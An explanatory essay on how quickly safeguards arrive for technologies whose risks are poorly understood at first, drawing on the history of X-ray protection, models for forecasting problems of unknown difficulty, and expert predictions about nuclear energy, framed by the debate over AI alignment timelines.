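# How quickly solutions emerge for technologies whose risks are poorly understood at first

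## What the question asks and what counts as a solution in time

New technologies often come into use before anyone knows how to make them safe. A safeguard may follow within months or only after decades, and for some hazards nobody has found one. Historians of technology and regulators have long asked what this early ignorance implies about how long a safeguard will take. In recent years, people have also disputed this question in relation to artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

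For any new technology, one side can argue that it will not be safe in time because nobody knows how to make it safe, and the other can reply that nobody ever knows at the start and solutions come anyway. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky takes the pessimistic side, arguing that researchers are not on course to align AI systems much smarter than people before someone builds them. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, in remarks reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, expects safety to come "as with every new technology", through repeated refinement, as it did for the turbojet. By November 2026, people inside the leading AI companies were split in the same way. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, relaying a report by the news site Axios, described some insiders who think the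 problem is fixable and others who want training halted.

In this brief form, both arguments lack a premise. Ignorance today leads to failure later only if finding a solution takes longer than the time available. Yudkowsky supplies that premise. He holds that the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI system would kill everyone, which leaves researchers one critical try. He also holds that they face a time limit, because better hardware and published algorithms let more and more groups build such a system. He grants that people would solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. Anyone who wants to answer him therefore has to dispute the deadline or the single try. He can accept the fact that earlier engineers also started out ignorant and still keep his conclusion.

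The optimistic argument must assume either that people can bear the harm done before a solution comes or that they will keep the technology out of use until it is safe. LeCun has asserted both. He expects mistakes with AI to hurt some people without wiping out humanity, and he has said that if nobody finds a good way to make such systems safe, "we won't deploy them". *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, which quotes this remark, objects that it amounts to putting the risk at zero. He is also predicting that people will show restraint, which engineers' past cleverness cannot establish. The optimistic argument also assumes that the solved problems people remember are typical of the problems people faced.

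### Hazards, solutions and deadlines

A hazard is a way in which a technology can cause harm. OPSS, the British government's product safety office, defines it similarly as "a potential source of harm", so a hazard exists before it has hurt anyone. A technology can have several hazards. X-rays can burn skin, cause cancer and damage hereditary material, and researchers recognised these effects at different dates, so the question of how quickly a solution came has more than one answer.

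A solution is a measure, or a set of measures, that reduces the harm to a level people accept. Some harm may remain, since ISO/IEC (1990), in an international guide for writers of standards, define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. A partial solution reduces the harm without reaching the accepted level, or deals with one hazard and leaves another. The accepted level also changes over time. In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a tolerable dose for X-ray workers that Lambert, in *Radiation*, converts to very roughly 700 millisieverts a year. When Lambert wrote, the limit for workers was 20 millisieverts a year, so protection that met Mutscheller's standard would now count as a partial solution at best.

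Pessimists about AI demand less of a solution than many of their critics assume, and the two sides do not disagree about whether it must be perfect. Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful system that carried out its task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

A clear approach is a line of work that informed people expect to lead to a solution if someone carries it through. Those expectations can be wrong. In 1898 a Denver physician, Stover, had a clear approach to preventing X-ray burns, but he was mistaken about their cause. In *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis*, he told his local medical society that February that the burns came chiefly from the kind of electric current fed to the tube, and that a proper static generator would prevent them. He offered his own body as evidence, having stood about thirty times for a quarter of an hour with his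 chest a couple of inches from the tube.

A solution comes in time if people find it and put it to use before the harm it should prevent. Where a hazard injures people one after another, this is a matter of degree, because a lead screen installed too late for one X-ray operator can still protect the next. In a one-try problem, nobody can survive or correct the first serious failure, so the solution must be in use before that failure happens.

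The deadline for a solution can also pass before anything seems wrong, because protection against a slow, irreversible harm has to arrive before the exposure. *Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) traced nearly 200 X-ray users who died of skin cancer. The median time from starting the work was 6 years to chronic skin inflammation, 17 years to a first malignancy or lost finger, and 31 years to death. Many had received the decisive dose early in their careers without feeling anything, and the better protection they used later could not undo it.

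A solution also has to arrive while the technology can still be changed. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him as saying that by the time the need for change is apparent, change is "expensive, difficult and time consuming". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust to the technology, gain an interest in keeping it, and resist control just when experience has shown what control is needed.

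### Three claims that people run together

"Nobody has an approach", "no solution exists" and "no solution will arrive in time" are different claims that need different evidence, though they sound alike in argument. Let *T* be the time from now until a solution is in general use, and *H* the time from now until the harm. "No solution will arrive in time" means that *T* is greater than *H*. "No solution exists" means that *T* is infinite, and showing this takes something like a mathematical proof or a physical law. "Nobody has an approach" describes present knowledge. It has no bearing on *H*, but it gives some reason to expect a longer *T*, and estimating how much longer requires a probability model.

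A solution must exist to arrive in time, but its existence is not enough. Even when specialists know of a solution, the harm can continue because hardly anyone uses it.

LeCun's reply to the pessimists confuses whether AI safety can be solved with whether it will be solved in time. He calls it extremely premature to make AI safety sound like an unsolvable problem, but MIRI's essay expressly denies that the problem is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Arguing that the problem is solvable doesn't answer his complaint that no such textbook will come in time.

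He adds an example to show that simple solutions can be slow to find. For the first decades of neural networks, most researchers built them with sigmoids, functions that pass training signals poorly through many layers. The ReLU works much better and is just max(*x*, 0), yet it took researchers decades to discover, test and popularise it. The example supports his point, but it doesn't show that alignment has a simple solution or that finding one would take as long.

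### From hazard to safety in four stages

Before a hazard is solved, somebody has to notice the harm, find its cause, find a remedy and get the remedy used. Public health officials use almost the same steps. The US CDC's *About The Public Health Approach to Violence Prevention* lists four: define and monitor the problem, identify what raises or lowers the risk, develop and test prevention strategies, and assure their widespread adoption. *The Public Health Approach to Problem-Solving*, from ASTHO, the association of American state health officials, words the steps more briefly and ends with "Take Action".

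When each stage waits for the one before, the total time is a sum:

*T* = *t*(notice) + *t*(cause) + *t*(remedy) + *t*(use)

In practice the stages overlap, so the total time is shorter than the sum of the stages. People try remedies before they understand the cause, and some users adopt a remedy while its inventors are still improving it. The lack of a clear approach concerns only the search for a cause and a remedy. Adoption may still be quick once a field has an approach, and it may take decades of persuasion even after a remedy is finished.

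### X-rays from 1895 to 1928

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and experimenters in many countries began using them at once. Doll (1995) reports in *Hazards of ionising radiation* that within three months an experimenter had produced a bald patch by trying to detect a coin through his head. A month later Thomas Edison complained of sore, red eyes, and before the year was out many workers had burned hands. *Low-Dose radiation risk in medicine* puts the first documented inflammation of the hand earlier, in January 1896. People therefore took two or three months to notice the burns.

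Finding the cause took four or five years. One writer blamed the rays in print in 1896, but the first president of Britain's Röntgen Society suspected electric charges, and others proposed ultraviolet light, ozone, platinum particles from the tube or chemicals in the fluorescent screen. By Doll's account, the argument ended when Kienböck's experiments on rats in 1900 pointed to the rays and William Rollins, a Boston dentist, confirmed the result in 1901.

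People began looking for a remedy before that. By 1897, a man who had suffered stomach pains from exposing his abdomen to X-rays for two hours a day had lost them after shielding his body with lead. Although Stover had great faith in static generators, he also told colleagues to shorten exposures and move the tube further away, which is sound advice whichever theory is right. From 1900 to 1904, Rollins published more than 200 papers urging physicians to shield the tube, narrow the beam and use as little exposure as possible. According to Lambert, Rollins considered the shielding adequate if a photographic plate outside the tube did not fog in seven minutes.

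General rules came much later. The German Radiological Society published a set in 1913, which Lambert counts as the first. The Röntgen Society recommended a code of practice in 1915, when the war had brought in many new operators, but few people seem to have paid it much attention. In March 1921 the death of the radiologist Ironside Bruce set off criticism in the British press. A national committee held its preliminary meeting on 18 May, according to the notice *X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee* (1921). In July 1928 the Second International Congress of Radiology, meeting in Stockholm, adopted the committee's proposals, with small changes, as the first international recommendations.

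The US Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray and Radium Protection* (1929) confirms the date and shows that the step was modest. It presents the measures as recommendations, "not fixed rules". They call for lead around the tube, from 1 millimetre at 75 kilovolts to 5 at 225, and a month's holiday a year. They also call for enough shielding at the operator's position that a rested eye in the dark could see no appreciable glow on a fluorescent screen there. The screen test closely resembles Rollins's test with a photographic plate.

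Nearly 33 years passed between the discovery of X-rays and the Stockholm congress. If the remedy was essentially in print by 1904, about 24 of those years, almost three quarters, went into turning known precautions into agreed practice. Getting the remedy used was by far the longest stage, although some of that time also went into improving the remedy itself. Physicians had no agreed unit of exposure before 1928, which made it hard to set a standard, and the hot-cathode tube that William Coolidge invented in 1913 greatly reduced doses to patients and staff.

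However, 1928 is a poor guide to when the work became safer. Kemerink and colleagues estimated the risk that a new X-ray user would eventually die from radiation. They checked what share of the victims named in a memorial book appeared on the early membership and congress lists of radiological societies. From that share they estimated the total number of users, much as ecologists estimate a fish population from the tagged fish in a second catch. In the United States in 1900–1903, about 118 people a year took up the work and 2.5 of them would die of it, a risk of 2.1 per cent. In Germany in 1905–1908 the risk was 1.3 per cent. For people who began in 1896, they estimate a risk of 24 per cent in the United States and 13 per cent in Germany, but they call these figures somewhat speculative because the calculation assumes a steady yearly intake of newcomers. Even with a generous allowance for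 error, the risk fell about tenfold before any radiological society had published a code, because equipment improved and users became more careful. The risk came close to zero only around 1935.

In 1897, experts had not agreed on an approach to X-ray burns, but a solution existed because lead stops the rays. Whether it came in time depended on the person. It was too late for Edison's assistant Clarence Dally, who lost an arm and died in 1904, but early enough for most people who began working with X-rays in 1904.

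For leukaemia, the delay came instead in noticing the harm and linking it to radiation, which took about half a century. The Stockholm recommendations list skin injuries, derangements of internal organs and changes in the blood as the known effects to guard against. They do not mention cancer, although skin cancers had appeared on operators' hands within about four years of the discovery. Physicians reported four cases of leukaemia after long exposure in 1911, but strong statistical evidence came only in 1944, when a comparison of death notices attributed 4.57 per cent of American radiologists' deaths to the disease, against 0.44 per cent among other physicians. According to Doll, specialists believed from 1928 until the atomic bombs of 1945 that they had found a way to use radiation safely.

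A meeting in Canada in 1949 concluded that any dose might carry some risk and that exposures should be as low as practicable. Shoe shops kept X-raying children's feet through the 1950s, and Britain issued its first specific regulations on radiation safety in 1961, sixty years after Rollins had confirmed what caused the burns.

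## What the lack of an approach tells a forecaster

In 1896 physicians were arguing about what caused X-ray burns, and nobody could have known that experiments would settle the question within five years. A forecaster at the time could only have asked how often people come to understand this kind of problem soon enough.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, gives that question a definite form:

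odds after = odds before × P(no approach | in time) / P(no approach | too late)

The lack of a clear approach at an early stage is evidence against a timely solution only to the extent that it is more common among problems solved too late or never than among those solved in time. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second lacked one, its absence would multiply the odds of a timely solution by two thirds. A forecaster who started at 50% should then go down to 40%, and one who started at 90% should go down to 86%.

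With the same figures, a clear approach would be much stronger evidence than the lack of one. Only 10% of the late problems had an approach early on, against 40% of the timely ones, so learning that a field has one would raise an even chance of a timely solution to 80%. The lack of an approach is weaker evidence because most problems of both kinds start without one.

The 90% and 60% are invented, and good figures would be hard to get. People tend to forget problems with an obvious remedy once someone applies it, so a historian who works from well-known successes will overestimate the share that began without a known approach. If the historian puts that share at 85% when it is really 60%, an even chance of a solution in time falls only to 49%, and the lack of an approach seems to make almost no difference. The percentages also depend on the deadline, since people would solve many problems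 within a century that they would not solve within ten years.

How hard people have looked for a solution also matters. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, studied a similar inference in physics, where scientists sometimes trust a theory because a long search has found no rival. They proved, under fairly weak assumptions, that the failed search makes the theory more probable because it suggests that few rivals exist. But the failure also supports, perhaps more strongly, the claim that the problem is too hard for present science. One of their assumptions was that the number of possible rivals is independent of the problem's complexity. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general result without this assumption.

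Their theorem concerns theories, but the difficulty they point out also applies to safeguards. Researchers may have no approach because no solution exists, because the solution is hard to find, or because few people have searched. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be moderate or very hard. In the first months, researchers might fail to find an approach 95% of the time if it is moderate and 99% of the time if it is very hard, so their failure raises the chance that it is very hard only from 50% to 51%. If decades of work would leave 30% of moderate problems and 90% of very hard ones without an approach, failure after those decades raises that chance to 75%.

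### A model of unknown difficulty

To turn a general direction into a numerical estimate, a forecaster needs some idea of how much work the problem might take. In 2014 the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a simple model for this, also published as the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He wanted to help funders compare problems such as fusion power and the Goldbach conjecture, whose difficulty nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

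He gives each problem a difficulty threshold, *D*. Researchers solve the problem completely once their total effort reaches *D*, and not at all before. He measures effort in any convenient resource, and the examples below use person-years (one person working full time for a year). The model is for problems that people need to solve only once and that don't closely resemble any problem of known difficulty. It isn't for tasks like proofreading a long book, where anyone can estimate the total effort from a few pages.

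Cotton-Barratt describes the required ignorance with a rough test: for no value *X* does the forecaster put more than 30% on the difficulty lying between *X* and 10*X*. Someone in that position has a smooth, wide spread of belief when difficulty is plotted on a logarithmic scale. He approximates it with a flat one, called a log-uniform distribution, in which each doubling of the difficulty is equally likely. It cannot be flat for ever, because the probabilities have to add up to one, so the forecaster picks a lowest plausible difficulty *x* and a highest one *y*. The chance that people have solved the problem by the time they have spent effort *z* is then

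log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

As long as *z* stays within the limits, every doubling of the total effort adds the same amount to this chance, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 person-years adds as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

That is the forecast before any work begins. If people have spent *z* without success, the difficulty must be greater than *z*, so the forecaster cuts off everything below *z* and scales up the rest. The chance that they succeed by the time the total reaches some larger amount *z*′ becomes

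log(*z*′/*z*) / log(*y*/*z*)

The chance of success from one more unit of effort is about 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*z*)), which does not depend on the lower limit *x*. It shrinks as the total effort *z* grows, until *z* comes near the upper limit *y*.

Cotton-Barratt also discusses a version with no upper limit on difficulty. A forecaster who doesn't know even the scale of the difficulty should use a power law, which after some failed effort becomes a Pareto distribution, with a long tail of very hard cases. After *z* units of failed effort, the next unit has a chance of success of α/*z*, where a larger α means a thinner tail. The chance of success between *z* and *z*′ is 1 − (*z*/*z*′)^α. He sees no way to derive α from first principles and suggests estimating it from a broad class of solved problems. A reader commenting on his essay asked whether any set of solved problems had ever followed a Pareto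 distribution, and he referred the reader to the paper that had proposed it.

### Ten years of work on one problem

Suppose that a problem's difficulty lies between 1,000 and 1,000,000 person-years and that people have already spent 10,000 without solving it. Under the model, they had a one-in-three chance of succeeding by this point when they started. The remaining range runs from 10,000 to 1,000,000, a factor of 100.

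If 2,000 people work on the problem every year, the total after ten years is 30,000 person-years, three times what it is now. The chance of success is log 3/log 100, or about 24%. If the field starts at 2,000 people and grows 25% a year, the total reaches about 76,500 and the chance is about 44%.

The yearly chances also move in opposite directions. Both fields start at about 4% in the first year. In the field that stays at 2,000, the chance falls to about 2% by the tenth year because each year's work adds a smaller share to the total. In the growing field, it rises to almost 8%. Two people who agree about how hard the problem is can therefore disagree about the outcome because they expect different amounts of effort.

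The example is slightly too confident by Cotton-Barratt's own test, because its range spans three factors of ten and each gets a 33% probability. Raising the upper limit to 10 million person-years would satisfy the test and lower both results by about a third.

### The record of mathematical conjectures

In a simpler model, a problem has the same chance of being solved every year, however long people have worked on it. Mathematical conjectures are convenient for testing this model because their dates are on record and many are still open.

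In 2014 the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the years in which people had proposed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. As Bergal explains in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, the group then used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival. For each age, the method calculates the share of conjectures still open at that age that mathematicians did not resolve then. Multiplying these shares together up to a given age gives the fraction still open after it. A conjecture from 1950 that was open in 2020 counts as open for 70 years and then leaves the calculation, so the estimate uses unresolved conjectures too.

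An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the result closely. This implies a chance of about 0.6% a year, 6% a decade or 45% a century.

However, the list contains the conjectures that people remember, which distorts the times. Bergal points out that an old conjecture may be better known if someone has solved it, which would make the typical wait look too short. Conjectures may also become notable because they were especially hard, which would make the wait look too long. The later part of the curve is based on few cases.

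Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, analysed a similar Wikipedia list of 144 conjectures, 60 solved and 84 open. Their best simple model has a constant proof rate of 1% a year, or about 10% a decade. They had limited confidence in it because the number of new conjectures had been growing about 2% a year. Most conjectures were therefore too young for anyone to have seen a long wait end, and this growth largely hides the true distribution. They also suspected that the list omitted many conjectures solved within a few years or decades. They tried three other families of curves, including ones in which the chance of a proof changes as a conjecture ages, but could not distinguish between them with the available data.

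Their paper responded to a forecast in *New Scientist*. Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland had used the time it took to solve 18 other problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. (P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check.) A sample of solved problems leaves out those that are still unsolved. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises when the recorded cases differ from the full set of cases.

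Hisano and Sornette's own figure was 41%, which also looks too high. They say it allows for growth in the number of mathematicians, yet a constant rate of 1% a year gives the same 41% for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. By 2012, forecasters already knew that the problem had gone unsolved for the first four decades. The same rate gives 11% for the remaining twelve years, and the problem is still open.

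The conjecture rates are far lower than the 24% in the worked example, mostly because of differences in how fast effort grows. A field that starts with 10,000 person-years of work and adds 2,000 a year triples its total in a decade. An old field that grows 2% a year adds only about 22% in a decade, and the log-uniform model with the same remaining range gives it a chance of about 4%. So the conjecture data are compatible with Cotton-Barratt's model, and a forecaster who applied 6% a decade to a young, fast-growing field would probably be too pessimistic. The data also predate 2026, when AI systems began to prove long-open conjectures.

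In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt looked for the same pattern in whole fields. If each doubling of effort yields about the same number of results, a field whose resources grow exponentially should produce results at a steady pace. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive this way, and American approvals of new drugs have risen roughly in a straight line while spending grew exponentially. Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher at the very start of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields but with the square root in new ones. If that holds for safety research, the model slightly underestimates the field's early progress. However, the number of leading contributors is a doubtful measure of progress.

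### Laplace's rule and Davidson's repair

Forecasters who have no list of comparable cases often use Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* attempts without success, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success. Forecasters can apply it without judging how difficult the problem is, but its main weakness is that it ignores difficulty.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows that if each year of research counts as one attempt, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so soon. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, rising to 99% if an attempt is a month and falling to 83% if it is two years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* attributes the rule's tendency to overestimate the probability of unprecedented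 events to the 50% chance it gives the first attempt.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes the dependence on the unit of time. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m*), which is the Pareto formula with α = 1 and with years in place of effort. A problem that has gone unsolved for ten years has an even chance of being solved in the next ten. This is still too hopeful where people had reason from the start to expect a long wait. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody should expect it to come down after another month, because most buildings last much longer.

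*Measure is unceasing* (Sempere, 2023) set up a direct test of Laplace's rule with 206 conjectures, which Sempere plans to check after a few years.

Davidson keeps the arithmetic of Laplace's rule but replaces its 50% chance for the first attempt with a lower one, taken from past cases that resemble the problem. At the setting he mostly uses, a first chance of 1/*N* falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures. He developed the method to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning computer programs that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a person. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020 lower the yearly chance only to 1/364. A forecaster's pessimism about a hard problem therefore comes mainly from how hard it seemed at the outset, and early failures matter most to someone who expected quick success.

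This makes the forecast depend heavily on the choice of past cases, which forecasters call the reference class. Davidson used the AI Impacts data to derive a yearly chance of about 1/170 for conjectures, but rated them the least informative of his four classes because proving a theorem is unlike building a technology. He gave more weight to the ambitious goals of scientific fields and listed 11 that people had achieved, in a median of 75 years. In *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a discussion of the work, he adds that even some of the best examples of quick progress took more than 50 years on average, and that the list omits the many failed projects. These figures don't transfer directly to safeguards. A forecaster in 1896 who treated finding the cause of X-ray burns as an ambitious scientific goal would have expected it to take far longer than it did.

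He also tried counting effort instead of years, treating each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one attempt. The number of AI papers had been growing about 11% a year, against roughly 4% for the number of American researchers in all fields. This switch from years to effort was enough to raise his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 4% to 8%, so the estimate again depended as much on expected effort as on past failure.

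One commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* called the framework useless because research has no clear-cut "first trial" to assign a probability to. Davidson argues that the method amounts to a spread of belief over the total effort required, so nobody needs to believe in literal trials. He also argues that the inputs affect the results far more than the shape of the distribution does. When people can name an upper limit, he prefers a log-uniform distribution, because his method then puts too much probability close to the starting point.

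### Where the assumptions matter

The following table gives the ten-year chance of success in the worked example when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Steady 2,000 a year | Growing 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 24% | 44% |
| Upper limit of 100,000 person-years | 48% | 88% |
| Upper limit of 10 million person-years | 16% | 29% |
| Pareto distribution with α = 0.22 | 21% | 36% |
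| 20% prior chance that the problem is insoluble | 17% | 32% |
| No chance of success in the next three years | 15% | 36% |
| Only 2,000 of the past 10,000 person-years count | 39% | 57% |

The upper limit affects the results most and is the hardest number to defend. Setting it at 1,000,000 person-years assumes that a million will certainly be enough. The Pareto row has no upper limit. Its α gives the next person-year the same chance of success as in the original example, but the results are lower because very hard cases remain possible.

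The basic model assumes that a solution exists. One reader asked Cotton-Barratt how long he would expect to practise before a spell from *Harry Potter* worked, and he agreed that the model gives the chance of success only if success is possible. Suppose that before any work began there was a 20% chance that the problem was insoluble. The model predicts that a third of soluble problems will be solved within the first 10,000 person-years, so the 80% chance that the problem was soluble splits into 27% for "solved by then" and 53% for "soluble but not yet solved". If the problem is still unsolved, only the 53% and the 20% for "insoluble" remain, and the chance that it is insoluble rises to about 27%. The 44% for the growing field falls in proportion, to about 32%.

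The more likely success seemed at first, the more failure should raise that suspicion. Davidson ran the same calculation for AGI, also starting from a 20% probability that it is impossible. After 64 years of failure, that probability rose to 23% if the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, and to 67% if it was 1/10. He thought the rise to 67% was implausibly large, and took it as a reason not to assume such a high first-year chance.

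The formulas give some chance of a solution tomorrow, even when everyone in the field can see that none will arrive. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges this for fusion, where nobody thinks that another $100 today will finish the job today. This mattered little for his purpose, which was to compare the value of extra funding over the long run, but it matters a good deal for a forecast with a deadline. The lack of a clear approach is most informative here, because a field without one is unlikely to have a finished solution within a few years. If success in the next three years is ruled out, the chance of a solution at steady effort falls from 24% to 15% over ten years and from 35% to 28% over twenty.

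Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, who proposed the Pareto distribution for forecasting AGI, avoided the difficulty by instead predicting when people will have a clear idea of how much progress is still needed. In the introduction reprinted in MIRI's *New Paper*, they compare this to predicting when an aeroplane "will start taxiing to the runway" rather than when it takes off. For a safeguard, the corresponding event is the discovery of a clear approach, and carrying out that approach takes additional time.

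Once people can measure their distance from the goal, they hardly need such models. Davidson's example is the number of transistors on a chip, which rose so steadily for decades that anyone could extrapolate the trend. His own AGI estimate deliberately ignored what AI systems could already do, and the progress since 2021 has made it a poor guide to the present.

Visible progress can also mislead a forecaster. Cotton-Barratt warns that one part of a problem may contain essentially all of its difficulty, so that solving the other parts helps very little. A field might finish nine of its ten tasks without bringing a solution any sooner, if nobody can start the tenth. If two hard parts are independent and each has a 44% chance of being solved by its own research effort, the chance of solving both is only about 20%.

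Davidson tested a model in which researchers must complete several independent parts. The chance of overall success starts very low, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines, which seems more realistic than a chance that is highest in the first year. But when he held the chance of success within a century fixed, the one-part and many-part models gave results within a factor of two of each other after about 35 years. A forecaster who estimates difficulty from past projects that also had many parts has already accounted for those parts, and would count them twice by multiplying their separate chances together.

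Some parts of the work take a known amount of effort. If a remedy must go through a trial that takes 1,000 person-years, the total effort will be at least that, however lucky the laboratory work is. In other cases, people know a slow route that would certainly work at 100,000 person-years, but hope to find a shorter one. The chance of success then jumps when the effort reaches 100,000 person-years, and the log-uniform model is reasonable only below that level.

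These formulas count every person-year equally, whoever does the work and with whatever tools. This simplification could change the results considerably for a young technology, though Cotton-Barratt, who recognized it, thought it would not change them much. If most past work used methods that could never have succeeded, its failure is weak evidence about the methods people use now. In the worked example, counting only 2,000 of the past 10,000 person-years raises the ten-year chance from 24% to 39% at steady effort.

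Davidson makes a similar allowance by choosing the date from which failures count. He moved that date from 1956 to 2000, about when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. With a first-year chance of 1/100, this raised his estimate for AGI by 2036 from 9% to 12%. But an optimist can always call earlier failures irrelevant, so the forecaster should be able to name the new tool or method and explain why the old work could not have succeeded without it. The forecaster should also check what new effort adds, because if a field grows by hiring people who repeat each other's experiments, its person-years rise much faster than its chance of finding the answer.

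## How reliable experts have been about hard problems

Every model of a problem's unknown difficulty needs a starting estimate, and forecasters often take theirs from specialists. Specialists' pessimism, like the lack of an approach, is evidence that a problem is hard only if it is less common among problems that people later solve than among those they don't. People who distrust expert pessimism usually cite a few famous mistakes, the best known of which concerns nuclear energy.

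### Nuclear energy from 1933 to 1942

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the hope of atomic power as "moonshine" at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Reporters took down different versions. According to the *Times* report, reproduced by Today in Science History, he said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. *Nature*'s summary, which appears in Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011), was just as sweeping. But *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of opinion about atomic energy since 1900, quotes a version limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge.

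With that condition, Rutherford was right. The year before, his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with accelerated protons. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. Even at 20,000 electronvolts per proton, the lower of two energies that Rutherford later discussed, the accelerator used more than 100,000 times as much energy as the splits released. Several American scientists agreed with him in the press. Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators in Berkeley, was unsure of success but called the problem a matter of marksmanship and planned to keep raising the share of protons that hit a nucleus.

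According to *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993), Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin for London, took Rutherford's remark as a challenge. He saw that neutrons, which have no charge, could enter a nucleus without being repelled. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would sustain itself and grow. He applied for a patent on such a chain reaction in 1934 and had the patent kept secret.

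The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, points out that Szilard's patent contained no workable reaction, because Szilard knew of no element that behaved as he needed. In one of his examples, beryllium absorbs a neutron and emits a bound pair of neutrons, and carbon absorbs the pair and emits a single neutron. Nobody had observed such pairs, and the chain would continue without growing. In another, beryllium turns one neutron into two, but this uses up energy instead of releasing it. Wellerstein concludes that a reader in 1934 or 1935 could reasonably have dismissed the proposal. A commenter on the post fairly objects that Rutherford had suggested paired neutrons in 1920, so Szilard's physics was less eccentric than it now looks, though Szilard still had no fuel.

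Further research at first made physicists more pessimistic. In January 1936 Niels Bohr told the Royal Danish Academy that the more they learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Szilard nearly gave up too. In the last days of 1938 he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent, because indium, another element he had hoped to use, had also proved unsuitable. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process Frisch named fission. A month after making his request, Szilard cabled London to disregard it.

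Physicists now knew that uranium could split, but not whether splitting released spare neutrons. Around 1 February 1939 Szilard proposed to Enrico Fermi that they keep their results secret in case a chain reaction was possible. Fermi answered "Nuts!" *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, recounts what followed, although it merges the events of 1933 and 1939. Fermi told the physicist Isidor Rabi that he meant there was a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and then put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

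By March experimenters had found the neutrons, and Fermi agreed to delay publication. On 2 December 1942 his team in Chicago started, controlled and shut off the first self-sustaining chain reaction. This was nine years after Rutherford's speech and just under four years after the discovery of fission.

### Judging the forecasters

*If Anyone Builds It* concludes from this story that even a renowned expert's first intuitions are often a poor guide to drastic change, and doubts that Fermi had any physical argument for his "Nuts!" His 10% estimate is harder to fault, because events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The outcome favors someone who had said 90% over Fermi by nine to one, but judging him properly would require his other forecasts as well. Fermi also changed his mind within weeks, and Robert Oppenheimer did so even faster. Oppenheimer "proved"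 to a colleague in Berkeley that fission was impossible, saw the evidence on an oscilloscope a few hours later, and was soon talking of bombs.

The optimists were better at predicting the outcome than how it would come about. Badash and colleagues find that all the hopeful claims before 1939 relied on making known processes more efficient, and that nobody anticipated a new phenomenon such as fission. Lawrence was right to keep trying, but hitting nuclei more accurately did not produce the reactor. Szilard has the best record. MIRI's *New report*, which summarises a case study by Katja Grace, credits him with predicting the chain reaction and a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. Even so, he was ready to abandon his patent just as the missing reaction was discovered.

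Bohr made a different kind of mistake. In April 1939 he argued that nobody could separate enough of the rare form of uranium for a bomb, because it would take "the entire efforts of a country". The American project eventually cost two billion dollars, so he had a fair idea of the difficulty, but he wrongly assumed that no country would make the effort. An expert who calls a problem hopeless may be judging how much work it needs or guessing how much work people will do, and physicists have no special knowledge of the latter.

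### Errors in the other direction

Experts have also promised too much. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, a banker who became chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, often said that nuclear electricity would be too cheap to meter. He knew that reactors worked, but commercial nuclear power was too new to have a record of costs. Szilard already doubted that nuclear power would pay when he told Strauss about fission in January 1939.

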